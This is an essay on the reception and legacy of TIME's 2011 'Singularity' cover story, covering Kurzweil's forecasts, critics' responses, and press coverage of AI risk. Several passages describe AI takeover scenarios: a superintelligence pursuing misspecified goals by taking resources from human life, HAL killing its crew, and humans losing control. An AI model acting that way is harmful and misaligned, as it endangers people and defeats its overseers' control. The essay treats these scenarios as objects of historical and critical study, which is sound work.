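# TIME's 2011 cover story on the Singularity: its reception and legacy

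## What the article said

"2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal" is an article by the American journalist and novelist Lev Grossman about the Singularity, a predicted moment when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Time (2011) posted the article online on February 10 and ran it on the cover of the issue dated February 21. Time introduced the story on the contents page of its Asian edition with the line "We're fast approaching the moment when humans and machines merge."

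Grossman was a generalist. According to his Time contributor page, *Lev Grossman*, he was the magazine's book critic and lead technology writer, and had written the best-selling fantasy novel *The Magicians*. The article's central figure, Ray Kurzweil, was an inventor who had built the first print-to-speech reading machine for the blind and had worked on music synthesizers and speech recognition. President Clinton gave him the National Medal of Technology in 1999. By 2011 Kurzweil, then 62, was better known as a futurist, above all for his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

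### The ideas behind it

Grossman uses two separate arguments for the Singularity. The older comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected that once people had built one "ultraintelligent" machine, such machines would design all the later ones. A machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer successor, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. It would produce superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in almost every field.

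Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that technological progress is exponential, not linear. He extends its trends until they pass the capacity of the human brain, which gives him a date. Good's argument doesn't provide a date because it doesn't include a rate of progress.

The article also mentions the Singularity Institute, a San Francisco nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It worked on "friendly AI", the older name for AI designed to have goals that are good for people. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, written after the article appeared, describes the task as designing AI that would stay safe and friendly after an intelligence explosion.

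### From the game show to 2045

Grossman opens with the seventeen-year-old Kurzweil's appearance on the TV show *I've Got a Secret* on February 15, 1965. Kurzweil played a short piano piece, and a comedian on the panel guessed that a computer had composed it. Kurzweil, who had built the computer, won $200. The panelists were more impressed by his age than by the machine. Grossman treats the scene as an early blurring of the line between organic and artificial intelligence, which nobody in the studio noticed.

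Grossman then argues that computers are getting faster at an increasing rate, so they might one day match human intelligence. They would keep improving after that, because they would take over their own development from slower human designers. He lists some of the theories about what would follow: people might merge with the machines, AI might treat old age and prolong life indefinitely, people might scan their minds into computers and live there as software, or the computers might "turn on humanity and annihilate us." He admits that this sounds preposterous, but asks readers to suppress the "intellectual gag reflex" and treat the Singularity as a serious hypothesis.

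Grossman then turns to the idea's history. He quotes Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion and credits the science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge with applying the astrophysics term "singularity" to Good's scenario in the 1980s. He also quotes Vinge's announcement at a 1993 NASA symposium that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. Vinge (1993) was more exact about the date in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

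According to Grossman, around 1980 Kurzweil wanted to time his inventions to the technology that would be available when he finished them, so he plotted how much computing power, in millions of instructions per second, $1,000 would buy. The figure doubled every couple of years. The pattern held when he extended the curve back to 1900, through vacuum tubes and relays, and he found similar curves for the cost of sequencing DNA, the number of Internet hosts and the number of nanotechnology patents.

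Kurzweil extended the curves to forecast that scientists would reverse-engineer the human brain by the mid-2020s and that computers would reach human-level intelligence by the end of that decade. He predicted that the Singularity would come in 2045, and that the artificial intelligence created that year would be roughly a billion times all the human intelligence that existed in 2011. In a sequel he published in 2024, he kept his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity.

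Grossman does not explain where the billion comes from. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of the book's argument, traces it to a calculation about hardware. Kurzweil estimates that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second. He expects $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s, and the world to be spending about $1 trillion a year on computation by 2030. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so one year's spending would buy about 10³⁵ computations per second, a billion times the human total. The "artificial intelligence" in the forecast is therefore computing capacity. Turning that capacity into intelligence depends on the first forecast, since Kurzweil expects to get the design from the reverse-engineered brain. Kurzweil uses similarly loose wording on his question-and-answer page for *The Singularity Is Near*,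 where he writes of "nonbiological intelligence" a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence.

The forecast also requires faster growth than the article describes. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the capacity of a single brain, which he put at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, by around 2020. Reaching 10²⁶ by 2045 would then take about 33 doublings in 25 years, or one every nine months. Doubling every two years would multiply capacity by less than 6,000 over that period, but the forecast requires a factor of ten billion. In his book, Kurzweil argues that the rate of growth itself rises. Grossman hints at this early on when he describes computers as "getting faster faster", but a reader could not derive the 2045 date from the article's two-year doubling.

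### The summit, the objections and the ending

Grossman then describes the Singularitarians, who expect the Singularity and think people should act on that expectation. Their annual conference was the Singularity Summit, which Kurzweil had co-founded. The 2010 meeting took place on August 14 and 15 at the Hyatt Regency in San Francisco, and the Lifeboat Foundation (2010) advertised more than twenty speakers in a ballroom with 1,100 seats. Grossman called the atmosphere "a curious blend of Davos and UFO convention." He found neuroscientists, nanotechnologists, an expert on the minds of gray parrots and the magician and debunker James Randi. An android chatted with visitors in a corner, and people handed out pamphlets for self-governing communities at sea.

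Grossman reports that life extension, the attempt to slow, stop or reverse ageing, was the most discussed topic at the 2010 Singularity Summit after AI. He describes a Harvard experiment in which the enzyme telomerase reversed age-related damage in mice. He also interviews Aubrey de Grey, a British biologist who sees ageing as seven kinds of accumulated damage that medicine could repair periodically, as owners do with vintage cars. Kurzweil, whose father died of heart disease at 58, was taking up to 200 pills and supplements a day. He aimed to live until the Singularity, when superintelligent machines could solve the rest of the problem or people could move their minds into computers and robots.

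Most of the doubts Grossman reports are about whether the Singularity can happen. He writes that many people regard it as nonsense and wishful thinking, a Silicon Valley version of the Rapture, the evangelical belief that God will take the faithful up to heaven at the end of time. The AI of 2011 worked only in narrow domains such as chess or search queries. The only critic he quotes by name is the biologist Dennis Bray, who argued at the summit that living cells can adopt far more states than electronic circuits, which lets them store information about the past and prepare for the future. An eyewitness account in SmartData Collective also presented Bray as the skeptic, in a debate over whether scientists know enough about the brain to build machines that replicate it. Grossman adds that a computer might pass for human in conversation without being conscious, and nobody would know how to tell.

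The article then covers the danger of AI in four sentences. Kurzweil concedes that some risk can't be removed, because nobody knows what a highly advanced AI would choose to do. Grossman remarks that it might not feel like competing with people for resources, mentions that the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) wants AI to be friendly, and ends with a quip about the "basic Darwinian error" of introducing a superior life-form into one's own biosphere. He thus presents the machine as a rival species, whereas MIRI considers it more likely that designers would give a machine goals that look safe, and that the machine would then fulfil them best by taking resources away from sustaining human life. Such a machine could do great harm without any hostility or competitive urge. Grossman does not explain what would make an AI friendly or why that might be hard to achieve. The only precaution he discusses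 is a ban on the technology, and he presents only the view of Kurzweil, who says a ban would require a totalitarian state and would drive the work underground, out of reach of the scientists who might build defenses.

The article also includes Kurzweil's answer to Bray. He sees no fundamental difference between flesh and silicon, and says his critics underestimate exponential growth. Grossman then describes Kurzweil's vision of life after 2045, in which people die only if they choose to and an intelligence spreads through all the matter in the universe.

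The article ends more cautiously. Grossman points to Facebook, the iPhone and IBM's Watson computer, then about to compete on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as small signs of the change. In a hundred years, he writes, Kurzweil and de Grey could look like the Founding Fathers, or their ideas could seem as dated as Disney's Tomorrowland. He does not say whether the forecast will prove right, but he praises the people making it for taking the future seriously.

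### How much space each subject gets

The text on Time's website has 51 paragraphs, counting Good's block quotation as one and a two-word exchange ("True? True.") as another. Sorting each paragraph by its main subject gives this division:

| Main subject | Paragraphs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The game show and Kurzweil's belief | 1–5 | 5 |
| The general case for the Singularity | 6–12 | 7 |
| Good and Vinge | 13–15 | 3 |
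| Kurzweil's career and manner | 16–18 | 3 |
| The curves and the forecasts | 19–23 | 5 |
| The Singularitarians and the 2010 summit | 24–27 | 4 |
| Life extension | 28–33 | 6 |
| Objections and open questions | 34–38 | 5 |
| Danger from AI | 39 | 1 |
| Why a ban would fail | 40 | 1 |
| Kurzweil's replies and bolder forecasters | 41–43 | 3 |
| Life after the Singularity | 44–46 | 3 |
| Signs in the present and the verdict | 47–51 | 5 |

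The article devotes six consecutive paragraphs, about 700 words, to life extension and one paragraph of about 100 words to danger, plus the earlier sentence about annihilation. These counts depend partly on judgment. A broader count that included Vinge's line about the end of the human era and the paragraph on bans would find three paragraphs on danger, but it would also find eight on life extension, because endless life comes up again in paragraphs 45 and 46.

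The imbalance partly reflects Grossman's material. The Lifeboat Foundation's notice for the summit listed regenerative medicine among the topics, although the organizers' press release, *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010), put intelligence augmentation in its headline. Kurzweil also made mortality a theme of his book. In its first chapter, hosted by The Kurzweil Library, he promises that people will be able to live as long as they want. He adds that this is "a subtly different statement from saying we will live forever," a distinction the cover line dropped.

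A count like this measures only emphasis. It cannot establish whether Grossman meant to play down the danger, or who chose the word "immortal" for the cover. It also isn't evidence of what readers took away, since they may remember one sentence about annihilation longer than six paragraphs about ageing.

### The missing half of Good's sentence

Grossman ends his quotation from Good with the statement that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make." In Good's paper, the sentence continues with a condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." The full sentence appears in Vinge's essay and in a longer transcription of the paper, flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Time replaced Good's comma with a full stop and used no ellipsis, so readers had no way of knowing that anything was missing.

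The cut changes the meaning. In the full sentence, the end of human invention depends on the machine telling people how to keep it under control. Without that condition, the sentence reads as a promise. Good had already raised the problem of control in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings." But he was not simply a pessimist. His 1965 paper opens by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, a claim Grossman also leaves out.

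Similarly, he quotes two sentences from the abstract of Vinge's 1993 essay but leaves out the next lines, which ask whether such progress is avoidable and, if not, whether people can guide events so that they survive. Later in the essay, Vinge names the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome.

Grossman may have taken Good's words from a copy that was already shortened, so this doesn't prove that he set out to remove the warnings. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat observes that writers frequently omit the second half of the sentence. Even MIRI, whose main concern was keeping such machines safe, ends the quotation at the same word in its FAQ, also with a full stop.

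## What supporters, critics and readers wrote in 2011

Grossman asked readers to treat the Singularity as a serious hypothesis. Most of the written responses came from bloggers, columnists and advocacy groups already interested in the subject, and Time printed letters from ten readers. These reactions show which arguments the article provoked and from whom, but they can't be used to measure public opinion, because the bloggers chose to respond and Time's editors chose which letters to print.

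### Surprise among supporters

Ronald Bailey, a science writer at the libertarian magazine Reason, saw the cover in the airport at San Juan, Puerto Rico. In Reason's *Time Magazine Stumbles Upon The Singularity*, he wrote that he was "mildly startled" to find the subject in "stodgy old Time." Bailey had reported for years from conferences on the Singularity and on transhumanism, the movement to extend human abilities and lifespans through technology. He thought the article "pretty respectful" and joked that a topic on Time's cover must be mainstream, or else past its peak. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, also noted the "generally favorable coverage." Both reprinted the passage calling the Singularity a serious hypothesis, but nothing about danger.

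Aaron Saenz of Singularity Hub, a technology news site, praised Grossman's plea for a fair hearing but worried that a story about one man, Ray Kurzweil, would invite personal attacks. Several critics later wrote about Kurzweil's pills, his fear of death and his talent for publicity.

Supporters of life extension disagreed about the date. Will Nelson, commenting on Fight Aging!'s *In 2045, the End of Aging?* (2011), thought 2045 was about right because personal computers had developed from nothing in a similar span and ageing was probably no harder a problem. Nelson also hoped the cover would bring "normal people" into the movement. Another commenter welcomed the publicity but noted that it didn't make the prediction more likely to come true. A third expected Kurzweil to postpone the date again by 2020, but he has not postponed it.

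### The missing pessimists

LessWrong is a discussion site whose members followed the Singularity Institute's work on friendly AI. One member started a thread there titled *Time Magazine has an article about the Singularity* and called the article "almost too positive." The member thought some objections to Kurzweil's version of the Singularity were worthwhile, but that Grossman had mainly reported the sillier ones, such as the comparison with the Rapture. The member was glad to see friendly AI in a serious mainstream article but sorry that the cover was about immortality. Someone replied that immortality was what Time's readers had on their minds.

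Another commenter objected to the line about Kurzweil's hope of bringing his dead father back to life. The commenter considered it the least likely and most shocking prediction in the article, and complained that Grossman gave no hint of how it could happen or how likely Kurzweil thought it was. A third noticed that Grossman mentioned Singularitarians who disagree with Kurzweil but didn't explain what they believe.

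In *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011), a skeptical blogger rejected Kurzweil's growth curves but found something very like Good's intelligence explosion plausible, if people could create an augmented human or an AI clever enough to start it. The blogger also listed obstacles. Such an AI might be too hard to build, war or recession could interrupt the work, and frightened politicians could stop it, perhaps with good reason. Even a superintelligence would face practical limits on how fast it could put its inventions into use.

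The Next Web's *The Singularity hits mainstream, but what more have we learned?* (2011) appeared on the day Time posted the article. Its writer complained that Grossman had left out the pessimists' case, probably to inspire readers rather than frighten them, and called friendly AI one of the most important issues ahead. The writer named Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's president, as a leading pessimist, but described the pessimists' fear as a machine that would enslave people and use their brains for computation, as in *The Matrix*. The institute itself worried about badly chosen goals, a problem that could arise without a machine wanting to enslave anyone.

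Readers who relied on a digest learned even less about the risk. The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future* reduced the article to five "incredible predictions," among them immortality, the return of the dead and the conquest of the universe. The danger took up one sentence, about robots turning on people in a "Terminator-style twist." Time did raise the question elsewhere: a LessWrong commenter linked to a video from the magazine titled *When Robots Attack! Should We Fear a Singularity?*

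### Computing and thinking

*Of human value*, a Catholic News Agency column, raised a common objection: "Humans think. Computers compute." It argued that human thought relies on values as well as rules, so a faster computer is no closer to thinking. Its example was Garry Kasparov's defeat at chess by IBM's computer Deep Blue. According to the column, the machine calculated outcomes until its work was finished, and only Kasparov was competing and knew he had lost. The column concluded that machines would never master human values and that no invention would be greater than its inventor.

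In *When Machines Fall in Love*, a blogger who writes about religion made a similar argument about emotion. The blogger argued that scientists may find the chemicals that produce a feeling but can't explain how it feels, and that computers do only what their programmers tell them to do.

Kurzweil had answered this kind of objection in the article. According to Time, he challenged biologists to name any mechanism in the brain that software could not model or at least match. This is a reasonable reply to a claim about what machines can do, but a weaker one to a claim about feeling, because software might match everything a brain does without feeling anything.

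The objection therefore contains two claims, which have fared differently since 2011. The claim about performance has proved wrong. By late 2026, AI systems had moved far beyond narrow domains such as chess and could converse about almost any subject, write essays and software, and prove new mathematical theorems. Developers trained these systems on enormous quantities of text and other data instead of programming in a rule for each task.

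The claim about consciousness remains open. A system trained on human writing can describe grief or joy whether or not it feels anything, and researchers have no agreed test for whether it does. The columnist's point about values is also still partly right, because a machine that can discuss ethics well may not act on what it says. But a machine doesn't have to be conscious to be dangerous to people or to outperform them, as Deep Blue did at chess.

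In *Welcome To the Machine*, Bornschein (2011) wrote that he had found Time on the bookstore shelf beside an issue of The Atlantic with a cover story on why machines would never beat the human mind. That story invited readers to complete a sentence beginning "The human is the only creature that." Bornschein observed that machines had disproved one answer after another, and suggested "experiences anxiety." His answer is harder to disprove because it names a feeling, and a machine's skill at a task can't show whether it has feelings.

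### The argument with Paul Allen

The most detailed technical criticism came in October 2011, when Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in Technology Review. The essay criticized Kurzweil's forecast rather than Grossman's article.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks their argument into steps. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware. Researchers could get that software by understanding the brain scientifically, by duplicating a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought each route unlikely to succeed by 2045:

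- Brain science advances through irregular discoveries, and they saw no sign that it was speeding up exponentially.
- Duplicating a brain takes more than a good scan, because researchers would also have to know how the scanned parts behave.
- AI research was far from building an equivalent, and its progress did not look exponential either.

They also described a "complexity brake," in which each advance in understanding reveals more complexity and so makes the next advance harder. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's neural structure "is getting harder as we learn more." This is a serious problem for the law of accelerating returns, because Kurzweil's curves track quantities such as computing power per dollar, and a steady rise in those doesn't show that scientific insight is growing at the same rate.

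Kurzweil (2011) replied on October 19 in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near* and had cited only a 2001 essay. Kurzweil said he had written the book to answer such objections, including the claims that software was failing to keep up with hardware and that the brain was too complicated.

Kurzweil also denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. The economist Robin Hanson quoted this part of the reply in *Kurzweil Rejects Ems* on Overcoming Bias. Ems, or emulations, are working software copies of particular brains. Kurzweil expected researchers to learn how each type of neuron works and how the brain's functional modules connect, and then use those methods to design AI.

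This answer makes his forecast depend on understanding the brain, which is where the complexity brake would apply. Hanson, by contrast, expected slow progress in understanding how the brain is organized, so he thought copying a brain was the more likely route.

The biologist PZ Myers had attacked Kurzweil's reasoning about the brain on different grounds. As quoted in *Is the Singularity Near?*, Myers rejected the idea that a relatively simple genome implies a brain that scientists can soon reverse-engineer. He argued that the genome contains molecular tools rather than the brain's design, and that the brain develops through interactions between cells that biologists barely understand. Myers also mocked a chart on which Kurzweil marked mammals, primates and humans as steps in an accelerating series. Someone could draw a similar series for the ancestors of cows, because choosing the milestones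 afterwards can make history appear to lead to any chosen endpoint.

In the 2011 article, Kurzweil expected scientists to reverse-engineer the brain by the mid-2020s, but they had not done so by late 2026. He gave later deadlines elsewhere, which have not yet passed. In The Kurzweil Library's *Nonbiological intelligence will dominate* (2003), he predicted success within a quarter-century, or by 2028, and in WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain* he said 2029. The neuroscientist Henry Markram, whom Grossman presented as bolder than Kurzweil, hoped in 2011 to have a complete virtual human brain running within ten years, but he did not succeed.

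AI advanced anyway, through systems built from scratch. Artificial neural networks are loosely inspired by biology, which lends some support to Kurzweil's talk of "biologically inspired methods," but their designers did not develop them by decoding the human brain. Allen and Greaves were therefore right to doubt Kurzweil's timetable for brain science but wrong about how quickly AI research would improve. AI Impacts had identified the weakness in their argument. Without comparable measures of progress, saying that progress is slow and the goal is distant does not show that researchers will miss a particular date.

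A LessWrong commenter had raised a different problem, that individual processors were no longer speeding up as they once had. Another explained that Moore's law still held, but that programmers would have to split their programs into parts that could run at the same time. This turned out to matter less for AI than it might have, because neural networks are well suited to parallel computing.

### A substitute for religion

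Wesley J. Smith, a lawyer and consultant to the Center for Bioethics and Culture, called transhumanism "a replacement for religion." He saw it as an attempt by people, most of whom believe only in the material world, to find hope in a universe they consider purposeless. Smith wrote that Kurzweil didn't want to die, but that wishing would not prevent it.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the comparison much further in *The Cult of Kurzweil*, published in Religion Dispatches. He argued that a genuine religious tradition was emerging, with sacred books, including *The Singularity Is Near*, bodily practices, such as taking supplements to stay alive until people could upload their minds, and a worldview by which followers could judge science and politics. Andrew Sullivan's blog, The Dish, picked up the argument in *Tech Transcendentalism* (2011).

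Geraci wrote that nobody could tell whether the predictions were right, and that the growing number of believers probably mattered more. His evidence included more than 1,200 applications for the 40 places in Singularity University's first graduate class.

Smith's version is less careful because it rejects Kurzweil's forecasts based on the motive behind them. A strong wish to live forever is a good reason to check the forecasts closely, but it doesn't make them wrong. The comparison also applies well to uploading and endless life, but poorly to Good's intelligence explosion, which offers nobody salvation.

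The Catholic News Agency columnist called the Singularity a recurrent blasphemy and cited the article's line that death "loses its sting," which echoes First Corinthians. Grossman wrote that line in his summary of Kurzweil's hopes. Kurzweil himself said in the article that audiences resist life extension because they have invested so much in philosophies about death, and that death is the major reason religion exists.

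### Distraction and credulity

The Center for Genetics and Society, in *Isn't It Time to Focus on the Real Future?*, objected to the amount of attention and money going to "a mere prediction for the future" instead of present problems. It noted that The New York Times, Newsweek and Wired had featured the topic in the previous three years. Smith gave an example, writing that children in Africa were dying of malnutrition and malaria while Kurzweil and his friends pursued immortality.

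The argument also holds only if people would otherwise have spent the attention or money on those problems, and neither critic offered evidence that they would have. (Researchers later ran experiments on a similar question, whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms.) The prediction must also be too doubtful to justify preparing for it, but someone who thought Kurzweil might be right would count preparation as a present problem too. Kurzweil did not answer this charge in the article.

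Smith also came closer than the other critics to discussing control. If computers ever did surpass people, he wrote, "we should pull the plug," and he reminded readers of HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL is an odd example, because it kills most of the crew before the surviving astronaut disconnects it.

Several writers thought Time had been gullible. Smith wrote that Time "used to be a real news magazine." Geraci wondered whether journalists who profiled Kurzweil expected to expose him or were "true believers." In Scientific American's *The Immortal Ambitions of Ray Kurzweil*, John Rennie similarly complained that a documentary on Kurzweil "fails to question his bold claims."

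Grossman reported doubts and left his verdict open, but he also wrote that the Singularity was no more science fiction than a weather forecast is. Forecasters learn within days whether they were right and have long records that anyone can check, while a single prediction for 2045 has no such record. The LessWrong complaint is the best evidence for the charge of credulity, because it came from people who wanted the subject to get a hearing and still thought Grossman had chosen weak objections.

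The critics were also wrong to dismiss the article's forecasts about machine intelligence and immortality together. AI has come much closer to the first than most of these critics expected, but no treatment yet stops human ageing.

### The letters to Time

Time's *Of Humans and Humanity* (2011), dated March 14, contains ten letters about the article. Four of the writers gave addresses in the United States and six gave addresses in South Africa, Ireland, Scotland, Germany and Italy, which suggests an international edition. Sorting the letters by their main point gives this division:

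| Main point | Writers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| People have a mind, soul or feelings that computers lack | Cronin, Malan, Record, McEvoy, Coburn | 5 |
| The planet's problems are more urgent | Zaremski, Stuart Smith | 2 |
| Life would lose its purpose | van Lieshout | 1 |
| Time presented nonsense as truth | Abbate | 1 |
| Superintelligence offers hope | Thomson | 1 |

Some letters could go in more than one row. Brent Record's letter is mostly a joke. He wondered whether the Singularity could produce a being with a sense of irony, and noted that his mother had made a human brain in nine months during World War II. Paddy McEvoy of Dublin made the most precise objection. He accepted the evidence for Moore's law but saw nothing in it to suggest that computing power would lead to consciousness or creativity, and he scolded the magazine for wasting readers' time on "magic."

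In one of the two letters about the planet, James Zaremski asked why people should live forever and thought they might destroy their habitat before Kurzweil's utopia arrived. In the other, Stuart Smith of New York did not object to exponential technology, but feared that farming and environmental practices would fail to keep pace with it, leaving the Earth unable to support its population in 2045.

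None of the ten writers raised the worry that people could lose control of a powerful AI system and be unable to correct or stop it. This may be because the article had so little about danger, but Time's editors may also have left out letters that did raise it. Elena van Lieshout mentioned danger, but she meant the danger that idle people would pose to themselves once machines had taken over their work. Joe Thomson of Ayr, the one clear enthusiast, came closest to a concern with friendly AI. He hoped that somebody could "program some humility" into the superintelligent computer so that it would find a cure for greed, poverty, disease and religion.

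## Did it spread the idea of superintelligence before 2014?

Several writers thought in 2011 that Time had taken the Singularity to the "mainstream", a word used by both Ronald Bailey at Reason and the writer at The Next Web. Big Think promoted a Kurzweil video, *The Singularity Is Near*, by saying that his theories had "entered the mainstream" with the cover. If they were right, the article introduced a general audience to superintelligence three years before the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known book on the subject.

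These writers already followed the subject, so they were guessing about other people. The Next Web's writer also found nothing new in the article for anyone who had been paying attention, and called it one more Kurzweil interview among thousands online. Press and Appearances' *How near is the Singularity?* (2011), dated the day Time posted the story, described the Singularity as "back in the spotlight," so the idea had evidently drawn public attention before.

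### How many people it reached

Time ran the story on the cover of its American, European, Asian and South Pacific editions, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. The contents pages for Asia and Europe list it above coverage of the uprising in Egypt.

MediaPost's *Magazine Circulation Suffered in 2011* reprints preliminary figures from the Audit Bureau of Circulations. Time's circulation was 3,314,946 in the second half of 2010 and 3,298,390 in the same period of 2011. The February issue came out between those periods, so about 3.3 million copies is a reasonable estimate for it. The bureau's list covers American consumer magazines and may leave out Time's other editions. No audited figure for the first half of 2011, or for this issue alone, is readily available.

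Circulation is only a rough guide to readership. Several people may read one copy. Better Homes and Gardens, for example, claimed about 38 million readers for its 7.6 million copies. But most of Time's copies went to subscribers, who received the magazine whatever was on the cover and may not have read the story.

Time's website also grew that year, from about 5 million monthly visitors in 2010 to 7.7 million in 2011, according to the Pew Research Center article *Gibbs takes over a troubled Time magazine* (Matsa, 2013). The number was the same in 2012, so one popular article from February 2011 is unlikely to explain the growth.

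A jump in searches, or in visits to Wikipedia's article on the Singularity, would be better evidence that the cover made people curious, but no figure for either in February 2011 is readily available. According to *The great decline in Wikipedia pageviews (full version)*, Wikipedia's counts for individual pages left out mobile visits until September 2014 and included visits by bots, officially about 15% of the total. Those faults could hide a small increase, but a large jump within one week should still be visible in the old records.

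### Coverage before the cover

Other large publications had covered the subject before Time. The Center for Genetics and Society listed earlier features in Wired in 2008, Newsweek in 2009 and The New York Times in 2010. Wired's readers were technology enthusiasts, but Newsweek and The New York Times had much the same general readership as Time.

The New York Times feature seems to have been similar to Grossman's article. The science writer John Horgan called the feature an "enormous puff piece" in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*. According to Horgan, it reported that Kurzweil intended to live for hundreds of years and resurrect his father, and that executives and investors were competing for places on Singularity University courses costing up to $25,000. It also mentioned a skeptic, the physicist Jonathan Huebner, who believed the rate of innovation had peaked in 1873 or 1916,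 depending on the measure.

Horgan thought the newspaper had implied that the Singularity deserved to be taken seriously because accomplished people believed in it. He replied that he also knew accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation more credible. TIME's critics made similar complaints about credulity the following year.

The press had also covered the danger. Forbes (2009) reported from that year's Singularity Summit and quoted Michael Vassar of the Singularity Institute, who said that people living after the Singularity would be "as powerless as jellyfish are in today's world." In the same year, The New York Times ran a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, California, where computer scientists debated whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control over computer systems. That story appeared more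 than a year before Time's cover story, which gave the danger four sentences.

### Thirty years of The New York Times

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) provides the best long-run measurement of press interest. Ethan Fast was a researcher at Stanford. Eric Horvitz worked at Microsoft and had co-chaired the panel behind the Asilomar meeting.

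Fast and Horvitz collected every New York Times article from January 1986 to May 2016, more than 3 million, and kept the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence," "AI" or "robot." Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, and marked which hopes and fears from a fixed list it expressed. Fast and Horvitz then calculated what share of each year's AI articles contained each hope or fear.

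A paragraph counted toward a theme if at least one of the three workers marked it. Fast and Horvitz tested this rule on military AI and found that about 81% of the marked paragraphs expressed that theme. Requiring two votes would have removed the false matches but missed 41% of the true ones. They chose the looser rule because many themes were rare. Loss of control, for example, came up only 231 times in thirty years.

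Their main findings were:

- The share of articles that discussed AI began to rise sharply in late 2009. In his own summary, HackerNoon's *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast put the share in 2016 at more than four times that of 2009.
- Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period.
- Loss of control became more than three times as common a theme, as a share of AI articles, as it had been in the 1980s.

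Two items on the list closely match Time's subject: the hope that a Singularity would benefit humanity, such as through immortality, and the fear that it would harm humanity by replacing or killing people. Fast and Horvitz plotted the two separately but described neither trend in their text. They reported that positive views of people merging with AI, which is close to what Kurzweil hoped for, had become more common, but they gave no figure or starting date.

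Time's cover can't have started the rise in AI coverage that Fast and Horvitz found, because the rise began more than a year earlier. They called the cause of the rise unclear, but noted that the rise followed the revival of neural networks and the front-page story on Asilomar.

The study can't show whether the cover added to the rise. That would require an estimate of how much coverage there would have been without the cover, perhaps from comparing people who saw the story with similar people who didn't. Yearly totals from a different publication don't provide such an estimate. Other events that month could also have raised interest in AI. Kurzweil gave USA Today an interview the day before Time posted the article, and IBM's Watson beat two champions on *Jeopardy!* less than a week after it. The New York Times was still writing about Watson's win in 2013.

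The figure for loss of control is even harder to connect with Time, because it compares recent years with the 1980s. Much of the increase could have come after 2014, when warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking attracted wide coverage. Fast and Horvitz found a similar trend in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015. This suggests that the trend wasn't limited to one newspaper, but it doesn't identify a cause either.

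### The Singularity Institute's new name

The Singularity Institute treated the cover as a success. An undated biography of its media director, Michael Anissimov, on World Transformed lists the coverage the institute received during his tenure. The list includes GQ, Playboy, Popular Science, The New York Times and Forbes, and ends with "a front-page article in TIME magazine." The list doesn't show that the article brought the institute donors or researchers, or persuaded anyone that friendly AI mattered.

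Time returned to the subject in 2013 with a special edition called *Secrets of Genius*, which included an article by Grossman on Kurzweil. *The next age of reason* (Press and Appearances, 2013) noted that the article closely followed the 2011 story, including Kurzweil's vision of an "immortal future."

By then the Singularity Institute had dropped "Singularity" from its name, becoming MIRI in January 2013. The old name was ambiguous. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) describes two different events that "Singularity" can mean. In one, machines become superintelligent and may threaten human existence. In the other, people become superintelligent by merging with technology, and overcome disease and ageing. Eden complained that the popular media mix them up.

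Grossman's article covered both, but Time advertised the second, with "immortal" on the cover and a contents line about humans and machines merging. Someone who learned the word from Time could easily have assumed that the Singularity Institute worked on living forever. This makes the change of name understandable, but it doesn't show that the cover caused it. The confusion was older than the article, and Kurzweil's 2005 book had done at least as much to create it.

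Academic interest in the subject also began before the cover. Eden organized conference sessions on the Singularity in Barcelona in 2009 and in Munich in 2010. Researchers from the Singularity Institute presented their work at the Barcelona session. The call for essays for an academic book, *Singularity Hypotheses*, went out in 2010, and the book appeared in 2013.

### Bostrom's book and the argument over influence

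Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discussed how a superintelligent machine might emerge, how it might behave and why it could threaten humanity. Fisher and Severini (2025) explain in *Making AI Inevitable* that Bostrom rejected the arguments Vinge and Kurzweil had used to predict when such a machine would emerge. He relied instead on surveys of AI experts, and concluded that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by the middle of the century, and possibly much sooner. Pueyo (2018) reports in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* that the median answers in surveys from 2012 and 2013 were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

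The book became a New York Times bestseller, and Bill Gates, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Peter Thiel endorsed it. Fisher and Severini credit it with enormous influence on elite opinion about the danger of AI. Pueyo wrote that recognized scholars and leading figures in the AI industry had accepted the possibility of superintelligence only "in the last few years."

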